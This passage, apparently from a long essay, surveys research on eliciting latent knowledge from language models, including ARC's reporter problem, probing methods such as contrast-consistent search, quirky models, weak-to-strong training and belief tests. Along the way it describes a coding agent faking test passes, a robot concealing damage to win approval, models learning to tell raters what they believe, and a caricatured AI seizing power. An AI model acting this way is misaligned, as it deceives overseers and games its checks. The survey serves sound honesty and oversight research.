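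ARC knew about the version of the problem in which the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people, and set it aside. Christiano and colleagues say this version was the main example in Christiano's earlier writing on honest answers. They argue that preventing the reporter from reusing that model wouldn't prevent it from building its own. A counterexample without reuse is also more general, because it applies even to a predictor that has no model of people.

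That is a reasonable choice for theory, but it makes the report less convincing about language models, which contain a lot of information about human opinion. A developer couldn't easily keep this information out of the network. According to a summary posted under Christiano's essay, he considered keeping it out of AI systems in general and found this hard to implement. With a language model, it would mean discarding most of the training data.

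The shared model of people could instead help the translator, but ARC is quite sceptical that this makes ELK easier. A reporter that specifies what words mean also specifies a lot about how people who use those words will answer questions, so a combined description of the predictor and the reporter could leave out whatever the translator already implies. In the example with 1,000 concepts, this would have to save more than 99,000 bits before the translator beat the pointer. ARC expects attempts to exploit the overlap to amount to "treading water", because a human simulator describes people's answers just as completely and is simpler.

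### Whose beliefs the network represents

The same text predictor can continue a physics lecture, a horoscope or a post by someone who thinks the earth is flat, and each time it must predict what that author would say. The simulated speaker is the author or character whose words the model is continuing. The speaker's beliefs may differ from the truth and from what the model has inferred about the truth.

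In a simplified picture, the model considers who might be speaking and what each of them would say:

P(answer | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) × P(answer | s, text)

where s ranges over the possible speakers. Suppose that the question about the broken mirror has a 70 per cent chance of coming from a folklore collection, whose author would answer "bad luck" 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it comes from a science page, whose author would give that answer 5 per cent of the time. The probability of "bad luck" is then

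0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645

If the question is whether the superstition is true, the science page might become 90 per cent likely. Even if both authors answer as before, the probability of "bad luck" falls to

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

The model has changed only its estimate of who is speaking and has learned nothing about mirrors, so the 64.5 per cent does not measure its confidence in the superstition.

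Asking for the truth also works by changing which speaker the model predicts. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that "please tell me the truth" might help, but notes that people tend to say this when they expect a lie, so the phrase could make false answers more likely. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a critique of an early method for finding a model's knowledge, suggests telling the model that it is an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. This might well improve its accuracy, but no superhuman expert wrote any of the training text, so a pure text predictor may only be predicting how people imagine such an expert would talk.

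A model may still have knowledge that none of the speakers has. For example, it might be predicting the transcript of a trial in which two witnesses contradict each other about a theft and a receipt turns up on the last day. To predict well, it has to estimate what each witness believes and will say. It also has to estimate what actually happened, because that affects what the receipt contains, and it might identify the thief before anybody in the courtroom does. Here "what the model knows" has a fairly clear meaning. In the mirror case, a network could predict nearly all the relevant text from what various people believe, without having any view of its own.

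Christiano and colleagues write that if language models become less comprehensible as they reach and surpass human abilities, it will be increasingly unclear whether the models "directly explain their own beliefs" or only predict what a human would say. They attribute this to ontology mismatch. But simulating different speakers creates the same uncertainty even in a model whose concepts are entirely human, since an astronomer and a flat-earther can mean the same thing by "earth" and "flat" and still disagree.

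In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed looking for a model's knowledge directly in its internal activations, without human labels, instead of relying on what the model says. According to *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Burns expects a network to have only about three features that behave like truth, which would make it feasible to pick out the model's own knowledge. The critique's reason for doubting this is that GPT models are very good at role-play and may therefore represent much of the variety of human opinion.

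The number of such features may matter less than this exchange suggests, because a few well-chosen questions can distinguish many candidates. But this works only if the candidates disagree about the answers and the trainers know which answers are right. Trainers can easily find questions that distinguish an astronomer from a flat-earther. Distinguishing the model's own view from that of the best human experts is much harder, because the two differ only where the experts are wrong or don't know. For that, the trainers would mostly need questions whose answers will become known later, such as forecasts.

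### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers pre-train the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward may depend on whether people approve of an answer, or on the outcome of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests.

ARC's problem covers models trained on human text. Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose a predictive model because it is the cleanest case, and that the problem statement applies almost word for word to agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes an AI that learns both to make money for its owner and to answer questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, and expects the merger because executives of the two companies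 have been in talks for a month, he would like it to tell the owner about the expected merger and the talks.

A coding agent can face a situation quite close to the SmartVault example. Suppose an agent is rewarded if a program it has to repair passes all its tests. It might fix the fault, or it might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. The test report looks the same either way, just as the vault's footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the footage perfectly. The owner understands the question "Did you fix the fault?", and it has a clear answer. The agent probably had to represent what its code does in order to write it.

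Rewarding a model for outcomes therefore removes much of the objection that it only learns to produce what people would say. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on what anybody has written about it, so a false belief about a software library can lower an agent's reward even if the belief appears on every web forum. An agent can also discover things by trial and error that nobody has written down, which weakens the claim that the model knows little that people don't.

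Even after training on outcomes, a language model's concepts probably still come mostly from text. A reward that is either "pass" or "fail" conveys at most one bit, so a million attempts convey at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is far less than the text used in pre-training. Unless training on outcomes changes the network's concepts a great deal, the optimist can still argue that the translation from its concepts to ours is short, and the pessimist can still argue that the network contains a model of people that takes little compute to run.

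Rewards for approval may tie words more closely to things, since a household robot has to learn what "cup" and "clean" refer to before it can please anyone. But people can reward only what they notice. A robot that breaks a cup, hides the pieces and puts an identical cup on the shelf earns the same approval as one that washed the original. Burns and colleagues write that a language model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, while one trained to earn high ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. EleutherAI cites research in which training on human feedback made models less truthful unless developers took steps to prevent it.

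Training on approval also gives the network a new use for its model of people. In pre-training it had to predict whoever was speaking, but now it can earn reward by predicting what the raters will believe. Christiano doubts that a different loss function would be enough to prevent this, because a model could learn to game that one too. ARC caricatures the danger with Cakey, an AI that gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake it bakes and eventually seizes power to force everyone to give it tens.

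| Part of the poor-fit objection | Effect of rewards for outcomes | Effect of rewards for approval |
|---|---|---|
| The model only learns to produce what people would say | Largely removes it | Changes the target to what raters approve of |
| The model knows little that people don't | Weakens it on tasks with a reliable test | Does little to change it |
| The same output both predicts and answers | Leaves actions and answers in one output | Leaves them in one output |
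| The model speaks for many people and has no view of its own | Weakens it, because success depends on facts | Weakens it, because one assistant character does most of the talking |

Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text won't necessarily do the job of a reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace" that it uses like pen and paper. They pointed out that latent knowledge can arise in at least two places, in the model that decides what to write and in the calculation it carries out there. Reading the scratchspace may reveal what the calculation found, but not necessarily why the model chose that calculation. A reward for the final result doesn't require the model to write down that reason.

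Recent work at Anthropic assumes that a trained model has beliefs of its own. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and imagine a "truth serum" that would make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. In research from 2026, Anthropic treats what a model says about a fact in a neutral context as its belief, then applies pressure and checks whether the model contradicts itself.

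This definition is practical, and it doesn't require researchers to decide which part of a network counts as a belief. Critics who think the model is only playing a character can accept it too, because it requires only that the character answer consistently when it isn't under pressure. But it only compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose the network has inferred that the experts are wrong about something, and the assistant repeats the experts' view with or without pressure. The two answers agree, so the test detects no lie. A human simulator could pass in the same way, by giving the mistaken human answer both times.

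## Experiments on whether elicitation methods find truth or human opinion

Since 2022, researchers have tried to read the truth directly from a model's activations instead of comparing its answers with each other. They have also tested what these methods find when they could pick up something other than the truth. Most of the methods use linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

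### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed for finding knowledge without human labels. They expected it to find truth because a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values, and they thought few other features inside a language model would follow this rule.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS makes two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This normalisation should remove the most obvious difference between the two, which is their last word. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability, p, that the text is true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

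[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises low confidence. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. CCS answers "yes" when the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high probability means true or false, since a probe that gives every true text 0 and every false text 1 also has a loss of 0. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading was more accurate.

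CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, then fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. They noted that the models behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the opening may have confused UnifiedQA only because it was unusual, and the result isn't clear evidence that a model's knowledge survives when its output is false.

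An earlier result had suggested that logic contributed little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, reached 70.1 per cent on the differences between paired activations without using the rule that probabilities should add up to 1.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Researchers at Google DeepMind disputed the idea that logical consistency singles out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature could be whether the question contains the letter k. Now take the probe

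p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The combined answer is [h(q) + h(q)] / 2 = h(q), so the probe reports only the feature. They also proved that one can change any probe's answers arbitrarily without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

They then tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, PCA and a clustering method, did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance level. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated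 "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a less artificial version, each prompt included a character called Alice, whose opinion of the review, positive or negative, was chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review. This seems close to ARC's human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the text. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

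A further test removed the matching words. Alice now sorted texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer for companies, because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet answered for the last text. When it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, although they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic. This is better evidence that CCS can pick up a character's view, though a probe could also have learned to reverse its answer for companies without representing Alice.

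### Whether the proof describes real models

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that bad probes exist. Such probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. For example, a list of random answers to a million questions satisfies the first theorem, but no linear probe with a few thousand weights could reproduce it.

A reader raised a more specific doubt in an online discussion of the paper. A probe that simply detects "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability, so its loss would be high. The reply from the DeepMind side was that the probe learns a combination of the added word and the label:

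| Word at the end of the prompt | p when the label is "positive" | p when the label is "negative" | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | No |

Each row has zero loss, and the answer depends only on the added word. But a linear probe can compute this answer only if the model's activations have a direction for the combination of word and label, in addition to the directions for each. The reader thought this would be "shocking" as a general claim about current models, but accepted it as a description of a possible worst case. If models represented every such combination, a probe trained to separate "true" from "false" in prompts ending in "banana" should do no better than chance on prompts ending in "shed", which isn't what people usually find.

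The DeepMind researchers answered that a probe would normally learn the simpler feature because it is more prominent. It would learn the combination only when normalisation had removed the simpler feature, as happens in CCS. They didn't claim that models always represent such combinations, and said it was speculation that they are common. But they thought a model might well need them when a statement is followed by "yes" or "no". The truth of an answer is itself such a combination, since "positive" is the true label for a good review and "negative" for a bad one. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would therefore also remove the truth.

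The banana experiment settles part of this dispute. CCS answers "yes" when θ · φ(x⁺) is larger than θ · φ(x⁻), where θ stands for the probe's weights and φ for the normalised activations. Suppose Chinchilla just added one vector for the word and another for the label. Normalisation would cancel the label's vector, and the word's vector would be the same on both sides, so the comparison couldn't detect the word. The probes that scored 100 per cent must therefore have used some interaction between the word and the label. So the proof described something that actually happens with this model and these prompts, not just a conceivable worst case. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary data contain equally prominent distractions.

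The DeepMind team had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS but gave up. They estimated a more than 95 per cent chance that CCS would not directly help alignment, and a 70 per cent chance that the wider class of unsupervised methods that rely on consistency would not.

### Models that make mistakes when Bob is present

The work above concerned methods without labels, but ARC asks what a reporter trained on easy, labelled cases will do in hard ones. To test this, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, so that a model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes mistakes that follow a plausible rule when the name is "Bob". One such rule puts a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, and another accepts a sum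 if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. In those prompts, "Is this true?" and "What will the model output?" have the same answer, just as ARC's two reporters give the same answers to everything that humans can label. In Bob's prompts, the two answers can differ. The best probe used logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights from labels, on pairs of texts like those in CCS. It recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance in Bob's prompts. The model had kept a representation of the correct answer that didn't depend on whether it was about to answer as Alice or as Bob.

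A harder test trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The share of the gap recovered is

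(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75 per cent from the unrounded figures. The share grew with the capability of the original model, at least within a range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. ARC worries that translation gets harder as models improve, and this trend went the other way.

Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This choice requires no knowledge of Bob's mistakes.

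CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions. When it used all the questions, as its inventors intended, it recovered 15 per cent, so being able to learn without labels didn't help it. However, CCS probes that worked well on Alice's questions rarely switched to following the model's output on Bob's, whereas supervised probes sometimes did.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without examples of them. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new question's outputs lay from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, a later comparison of such detectors on quirky models found none that worked on every task.

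These models are easier subjects than ARC's predictor because each learned the truth in pre-training and then acquired a simple rule for Bob through a small change to its weights. Fine-tuning all the weights instead lowered the share the best probe recovered on the harder test from 76 to 69 per cent in the models compared. Varying the wording made little difference to that probe in Mistral 7B, but it cut CCS's share from 67 per cent to about zero.

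### Strong models with weak supervisors

The model contained Bob's mistakes, but the probe was trained on correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead used labels that contained mistakes. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model learned to predict the small model's labels, it would copy the mistakes, as a human simulator does.

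On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

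An example with invented numbers shows how much can be inferred about copying from such a result. Suppose the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the student would get 900 right if trained on correct labels but gets 750 right when trained on the supervisor's labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap between 600 and 900. It gets 250 questions wrong and the supervisor gets 400 wrong, so it must have avoided at least 150 of the supervisor's mistakes. Its 250 wrong answers may all be copies of the supervisor's, or some may be its own mistakes.

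The OpenAI team gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. They called the first imitation saliency. A large model has probably never had to predict a small model's mistakes, but future models will have detailed representations of how people behave, so imitating a human supervisor may be easier for them. The second is pretraining leakage, meaning that the student's pretraining data already included text by people who could do the tasks. Christiano had a similar worry about his translation experiment.

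### The stress tests of February 2026

Researchers continued to develop unsupervised methods after the criticism of CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a different normalisation to keep a probe from picking up prominent features instead of knowledge. Internal coherence maximization, introduced in 2025, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones.

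Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that results like this came from convenient data. Standard test sets usually have no feature more prominent than truth, about as many true examples as false ones, and a definite answer to every question. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested probes and prompting methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The methods included CCS, PCA, a probe trained on easy number comparisons, and a relative of the coherence method that uses less compute, in which the model's own labels become the examples in its next prompt.

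One test used maths problems with a correct and an incorrect solution. The prompt added that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. By comparison, extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. A 10-point fall can mean that a method follows the professor on a third of the questions. For example, suppose a method is right 80 per cent of the time without the professor's opinion. Because the professor is right half the time, always picking his answer on a third of the questions would lower the method's accuracy to 70 per cent.

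Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes agreed more with the labels for leaning than with those for accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness. These failures occurred even though no odd word had been inserted. The researchers conclude that the methods mostly label by whatever is most prominent to the model, though they infer prominence partly from these same results.

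To test unbalanced data, they varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set. This is expected, because every text ending in "true" is then true, so subtracting the average of those texts should remove truth along with the last word. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but both methods then did as well as usual or better, which surprised the researchers.

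Computer security is a more realistic case, because nearly all the commands that a monitor checks are harmless. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use the unbalanced examples, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious sequences. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Even the higher score may partly reflect differences in authorship, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

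The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. The researchers measured this with

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the truth scores for maths and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If a method gives every political claim the same middling score, the result is 100 per cent. If it treats both subjects alike, the result is 50. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. With equal averages, 60 per cent would mean that the political scores varied two-thirds as much as the maths scores. CCS failed in a different way, because it mainly separated maths from politics.

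Two remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. One combined many probes, in the hope that some of them track truth, and the other trained a probe on the CCS loss together with labelled easy questions. The new normalisation from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor.

The researchers gave unsupervised probes an advantage by using correct labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". Someone with a real superhuman model couldn't do that. But Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the model, and they asked for immediate answers without written reasoning. Their results are evidence against probes and prompts that take little compute, but weaker evidence about what a developer could achieve by training.

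### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) tests a training method intended for this situation. Each training prompt begins with a description of whoever is judging the answer, including that judge's faults. The model can then learn that a certain judge likes flattery without learning to flatter everybody. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better judge than any in training. The paper presents this as a way to elicit latent knowledge, in which the model applies what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

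In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from political answers with a progressive or conservative slant, and the prompt named the slant. The final test asked for answers that would satisfy an unbiased judge, which no training prompt had mentioned. In the other experiment, Qwen2.5 7B checked simple sums. Its prompt gave the judge's "suggestibility" as a percentage, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong sum rose with that percentage. The final test set suggestibility to zero. Both experiments had two comparison groups, one without these descriptions and one with them randomly shuffled.

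| Model | Even-handed on politics | Wrongly agreed with a sum | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The method clearly beat both comparison groups. On politics, though, it undid less than half of the damage from the slanted data, and the original model did better than all three trained versions. Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the gain because the AI model that judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data. On the sums, the average combines six training runs that learned to follow the description with three that remained about as sycophantic as before.

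The rewards in the second experiment closely reproduce ARC's tie between two reporters. When the user's sum is wrong, saying so earns 1, and agreeing earns s, which varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 with the judge's suggestibility. A model that can't see s earns 1 on average either way. When the sum is right, both an honest model and a flatterer do best by agreeing. The two therefore earn the same on average, apart from a small bonus for varied answers, and training without descriptions hardly changed the model.

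Descriptions break this tie, but partly by rewarding honesty directly. Whenever s is below 1, pointing out a wrong sum gets a higher reward than agreeing with it, and this holds for half of the training prompts. The final test, with s at 0, only extends what the model had already been trained to do for stricter judges, and that training required the trainers to know which sums were wrong. The political experiment is a better test because no training example was unbiased, but it tests for even-handedness, which is a style of answering rather than a hidden fact.

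Harris and colleagues discuss the objection that a model might treat the description of an imaginary judge as a clue to which of its real evaluators is judging it, and give the answer that the best of them would accept. Such a model would be a human simulator on any question that every real evaluator gets wrong. Harris and colleagues think this is unlikely to defeat the method entirely, but say they are uncertain.

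### Prominence and simplicity

The small size of the successful probes is some evidence that honest translation is easy. In the quirky models, a single set of weights on one layer was enough to read the truth even when the model's output was false. In the DeepMind tests, a probe trained on correct labels worked well even with the distractions present. For facts like these, truth has a short description given the network. ARC's argument about description length lacked this kind of evidence.

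But every linear probe on a given layer has the same number of weights, whether it detects truth, bananas or a professor's opinion, so the number of weights can't explain why training finds one rather than another. PCA chooses the direction with the most variation, and CCS often ends up with similar answers. The experiments therefore show a bias towards prominent features, and prominence depends on the prompt, the layer and the model. These methods appear to find truth when it is the most prominent feature that fits the loss, but adding a single sentence about a professor to the prompt can make another feature more prominent.

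Labels on easy questions help because they exclude most irrelevant features, though not a feature that agrees with the truth on every easy question. The late-layer probes that followed Bob had found such a feature. The fine-tuning results suggest a similar bias in whole networks. Harris and colleagues read the OpenAI results as evidence that a strong model corrects its supervisor's errors when the intended concept is already prominent in it. Extra unsupervised training on text related to the task improved the strong model, which supports this reading. They expect a strong model to keep errors that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user.

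The sceptics' claim holds in a limited form. In today's models, truth is often easy to learn from a few clean labels, but training is not guaranteed to find it rather than a prominent opinion. Neither result tests ARC's claim that translation eventually becomes more complex than simulation, because none of these models had concepts that people struggle to understand.

### Questions that nobody can mark

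To score any of these experiments, the researchers needed the right answers. They could hide the answers from the probe, or replace them with a weaker model's guesses, but they had to know them. This restricts which bad reporters an experiment can expose:

| Who knows the answer | Direct translator | Reporter that copies the labellers | Reporter that copies the best experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Right | Right | Right |
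| Only the experimenters | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No human | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

An experimenter can score answers only in the first two rows, and a reporter that copies the best experts gets full marks in both. That bad reporter matters most for a superhuman model, since developers would presumably use the best labels they could get. A failure in these tests is therefore more informative than a success. If a method follows a professor who is wrong half the time, it would be rash to trust it to report the truth when a consensus that is nearly always right is wrong.

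Experiments can still vary how far the model is ahead of its labellers and check whether honest reporting gets easier or harder as the gap grows. The trend in the quirky models is mildly encouraging, but imitation saliency could reverse it, since larger models also get better at predicting people. A method may be useful even without a guarantee. Mallen and colleagues point out that a reporter no more accurate than human experts would still help if it made different mistakes from theirs.

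Forecasts only partly avoid the problem, even though people can check them later. If a reporter makes the same wrong forecast as the experts, it may have copied them, or it may have correctly reported what the model expected. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the model believed, which is what the reporter was supposed to reveal.

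## Experiments on whether language models hold stable beliefs

A researcher can test whether a model has anything like beliefs without knowing what it believes about hard questions. Simple statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" are enough. An internal state, or a pattern in the model's behaviour, should meet four requirements before anyone calls it a belief:

- It should be accurate about matters that the training data covered well. It must also be able to be wrong, since a state that can never misrepresent anything doesn't represent anything.
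- It should be consistent. If it marks a statement as true, it should mark a paraphrase as true and the negation as false.
- It should be stable when irrelevant parts of the context change, though new evidence may change it.
- The model should use it in producing answers and decisions.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the last requirement with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His niece can forecast prices accurately by reversing his tips. Her forecasts depend on what he tells her, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares based on what he himself believes. A probe may likewise extract accurate answers from information that the network never uses to guide what it does.

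People don't meet these requirements perfectly either. They answer differently when a question is reworded, and the probabilities they assign to competing outcomes don't always sum to one. A few inconsistencies in a model are therefore weak evidence that it has no beliefs.

### Negation and other logical tests

Levinstein and Herrmann raised this doubt early. They rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network trained on statements labelled true or false, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. Depending on the layer, probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated versions of such statements. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

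Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the lower figures suggest that the probes had learned something systematic. They may have detected whether the things named in a sentence usually go together. Let P be the true sentence "Oslo is in Norway" and Q be the false sentence "Lima is in Chile".

| Statement | Correct answer | Answer from a probe that detects familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|
| P | True | True |
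| Q | False | False |
| Not P | False | True |
| Not Q | True | False |
| P or Q | True | One familiar pairing, one unfamiliar |
| P and Q | False | One familiar pairing, one unfamiliar |

This probe is right about every simple statement and wrong about every negation. It can't distinguish "P or Q" from "P and Q", because both contain the same pairings. A probe that reads truth should get all six right, provided the model has computed the truth of the whole sentence. That condition matters most for the last two rows, because a model could have a correct belief about Oslo but fail to combine it with its belief about Lima.

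Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on statements paired with their negations. The probes were between 50 and 57 per cent accurate, and at two of the three layers they had mostly learned to detect the negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that language models lack beliefs. They argued that tracking the truth may help a model predict words, so whether a model tracks the truth is an empirical question. They were replying to critics who had argued that a system which only predicts words can't be sensitive to truth.

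Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the models, not the probes, caused the inconsistency. They tested eight Llama models on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical symbols. For each topic, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested the probes on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

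| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 of 6 |

The pass mark of four topics out of six is low. A feature unrelated to truth, and equally likely to land on either side of 0.5, would succeed on at least four of six independent topics about 34 per cent of the time, and on all six only once in 64 attempts. The trend across models is therefore more convincing than any single model's score of four. Bao and colleagues didn't retest LLaMA 30B, so their explanation of the earlier failure is plausible but unconfirmed. They did check that the probes weren't producing the pattern themselves. On a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes scored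 between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

The tests of "and", "or" and question answering used only Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple statements passed on compound statements of both kinds, though they did worse with "or" on three topics. The probes also worked on exam questions and trivia. Including wrong answers among the worked examples in the exam prompts hardly affected the probes, which is some evidence of stability as well as consistency.

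In a practical test, the model answered trivia questions and a probe filtered its answers. The model was right 55 per cent of the time. The probe kept 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were right. Out of 100 answers, it rejected about 16 of the 45 wrong ones and 4 of the 55 right ones. The probe was useful, but it let through nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably track an overlap between truth and widely accepted belief. Logical tests can't easily separate the two, because someone who accepts "P" normally rejects "not P" and accepts "P or Q". Majority opinion can fail such a test. If one person accepts both P and Q, another only P and a third only Q, most of them accept P and most accept Q, but most reject "P and Q". But a single well-informed expert would pass, so passing doesn't rule out a reporter that copies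 the best experts.

### Beliefs inferred from decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for evidence of beliefs in models' behavior. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 separate prompts for each case, three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision.

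Many of the decisions were equivalent. Suppose a bet pays 4 points if an event happens and costs 1 point if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected gain is

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

which is positive when p is above 20 per cent. The threshold is the same if missing a real case costs four times as much as a false alarm, or if the prompt simply says to act above 20 per cent. A model that has one degree of belief and follows the instructions should decide the same way each time.

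Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about each case by a single number, z, between 0 and 1. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with z:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), and α and β are fitted for each prompt. They then estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate for framings and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement.

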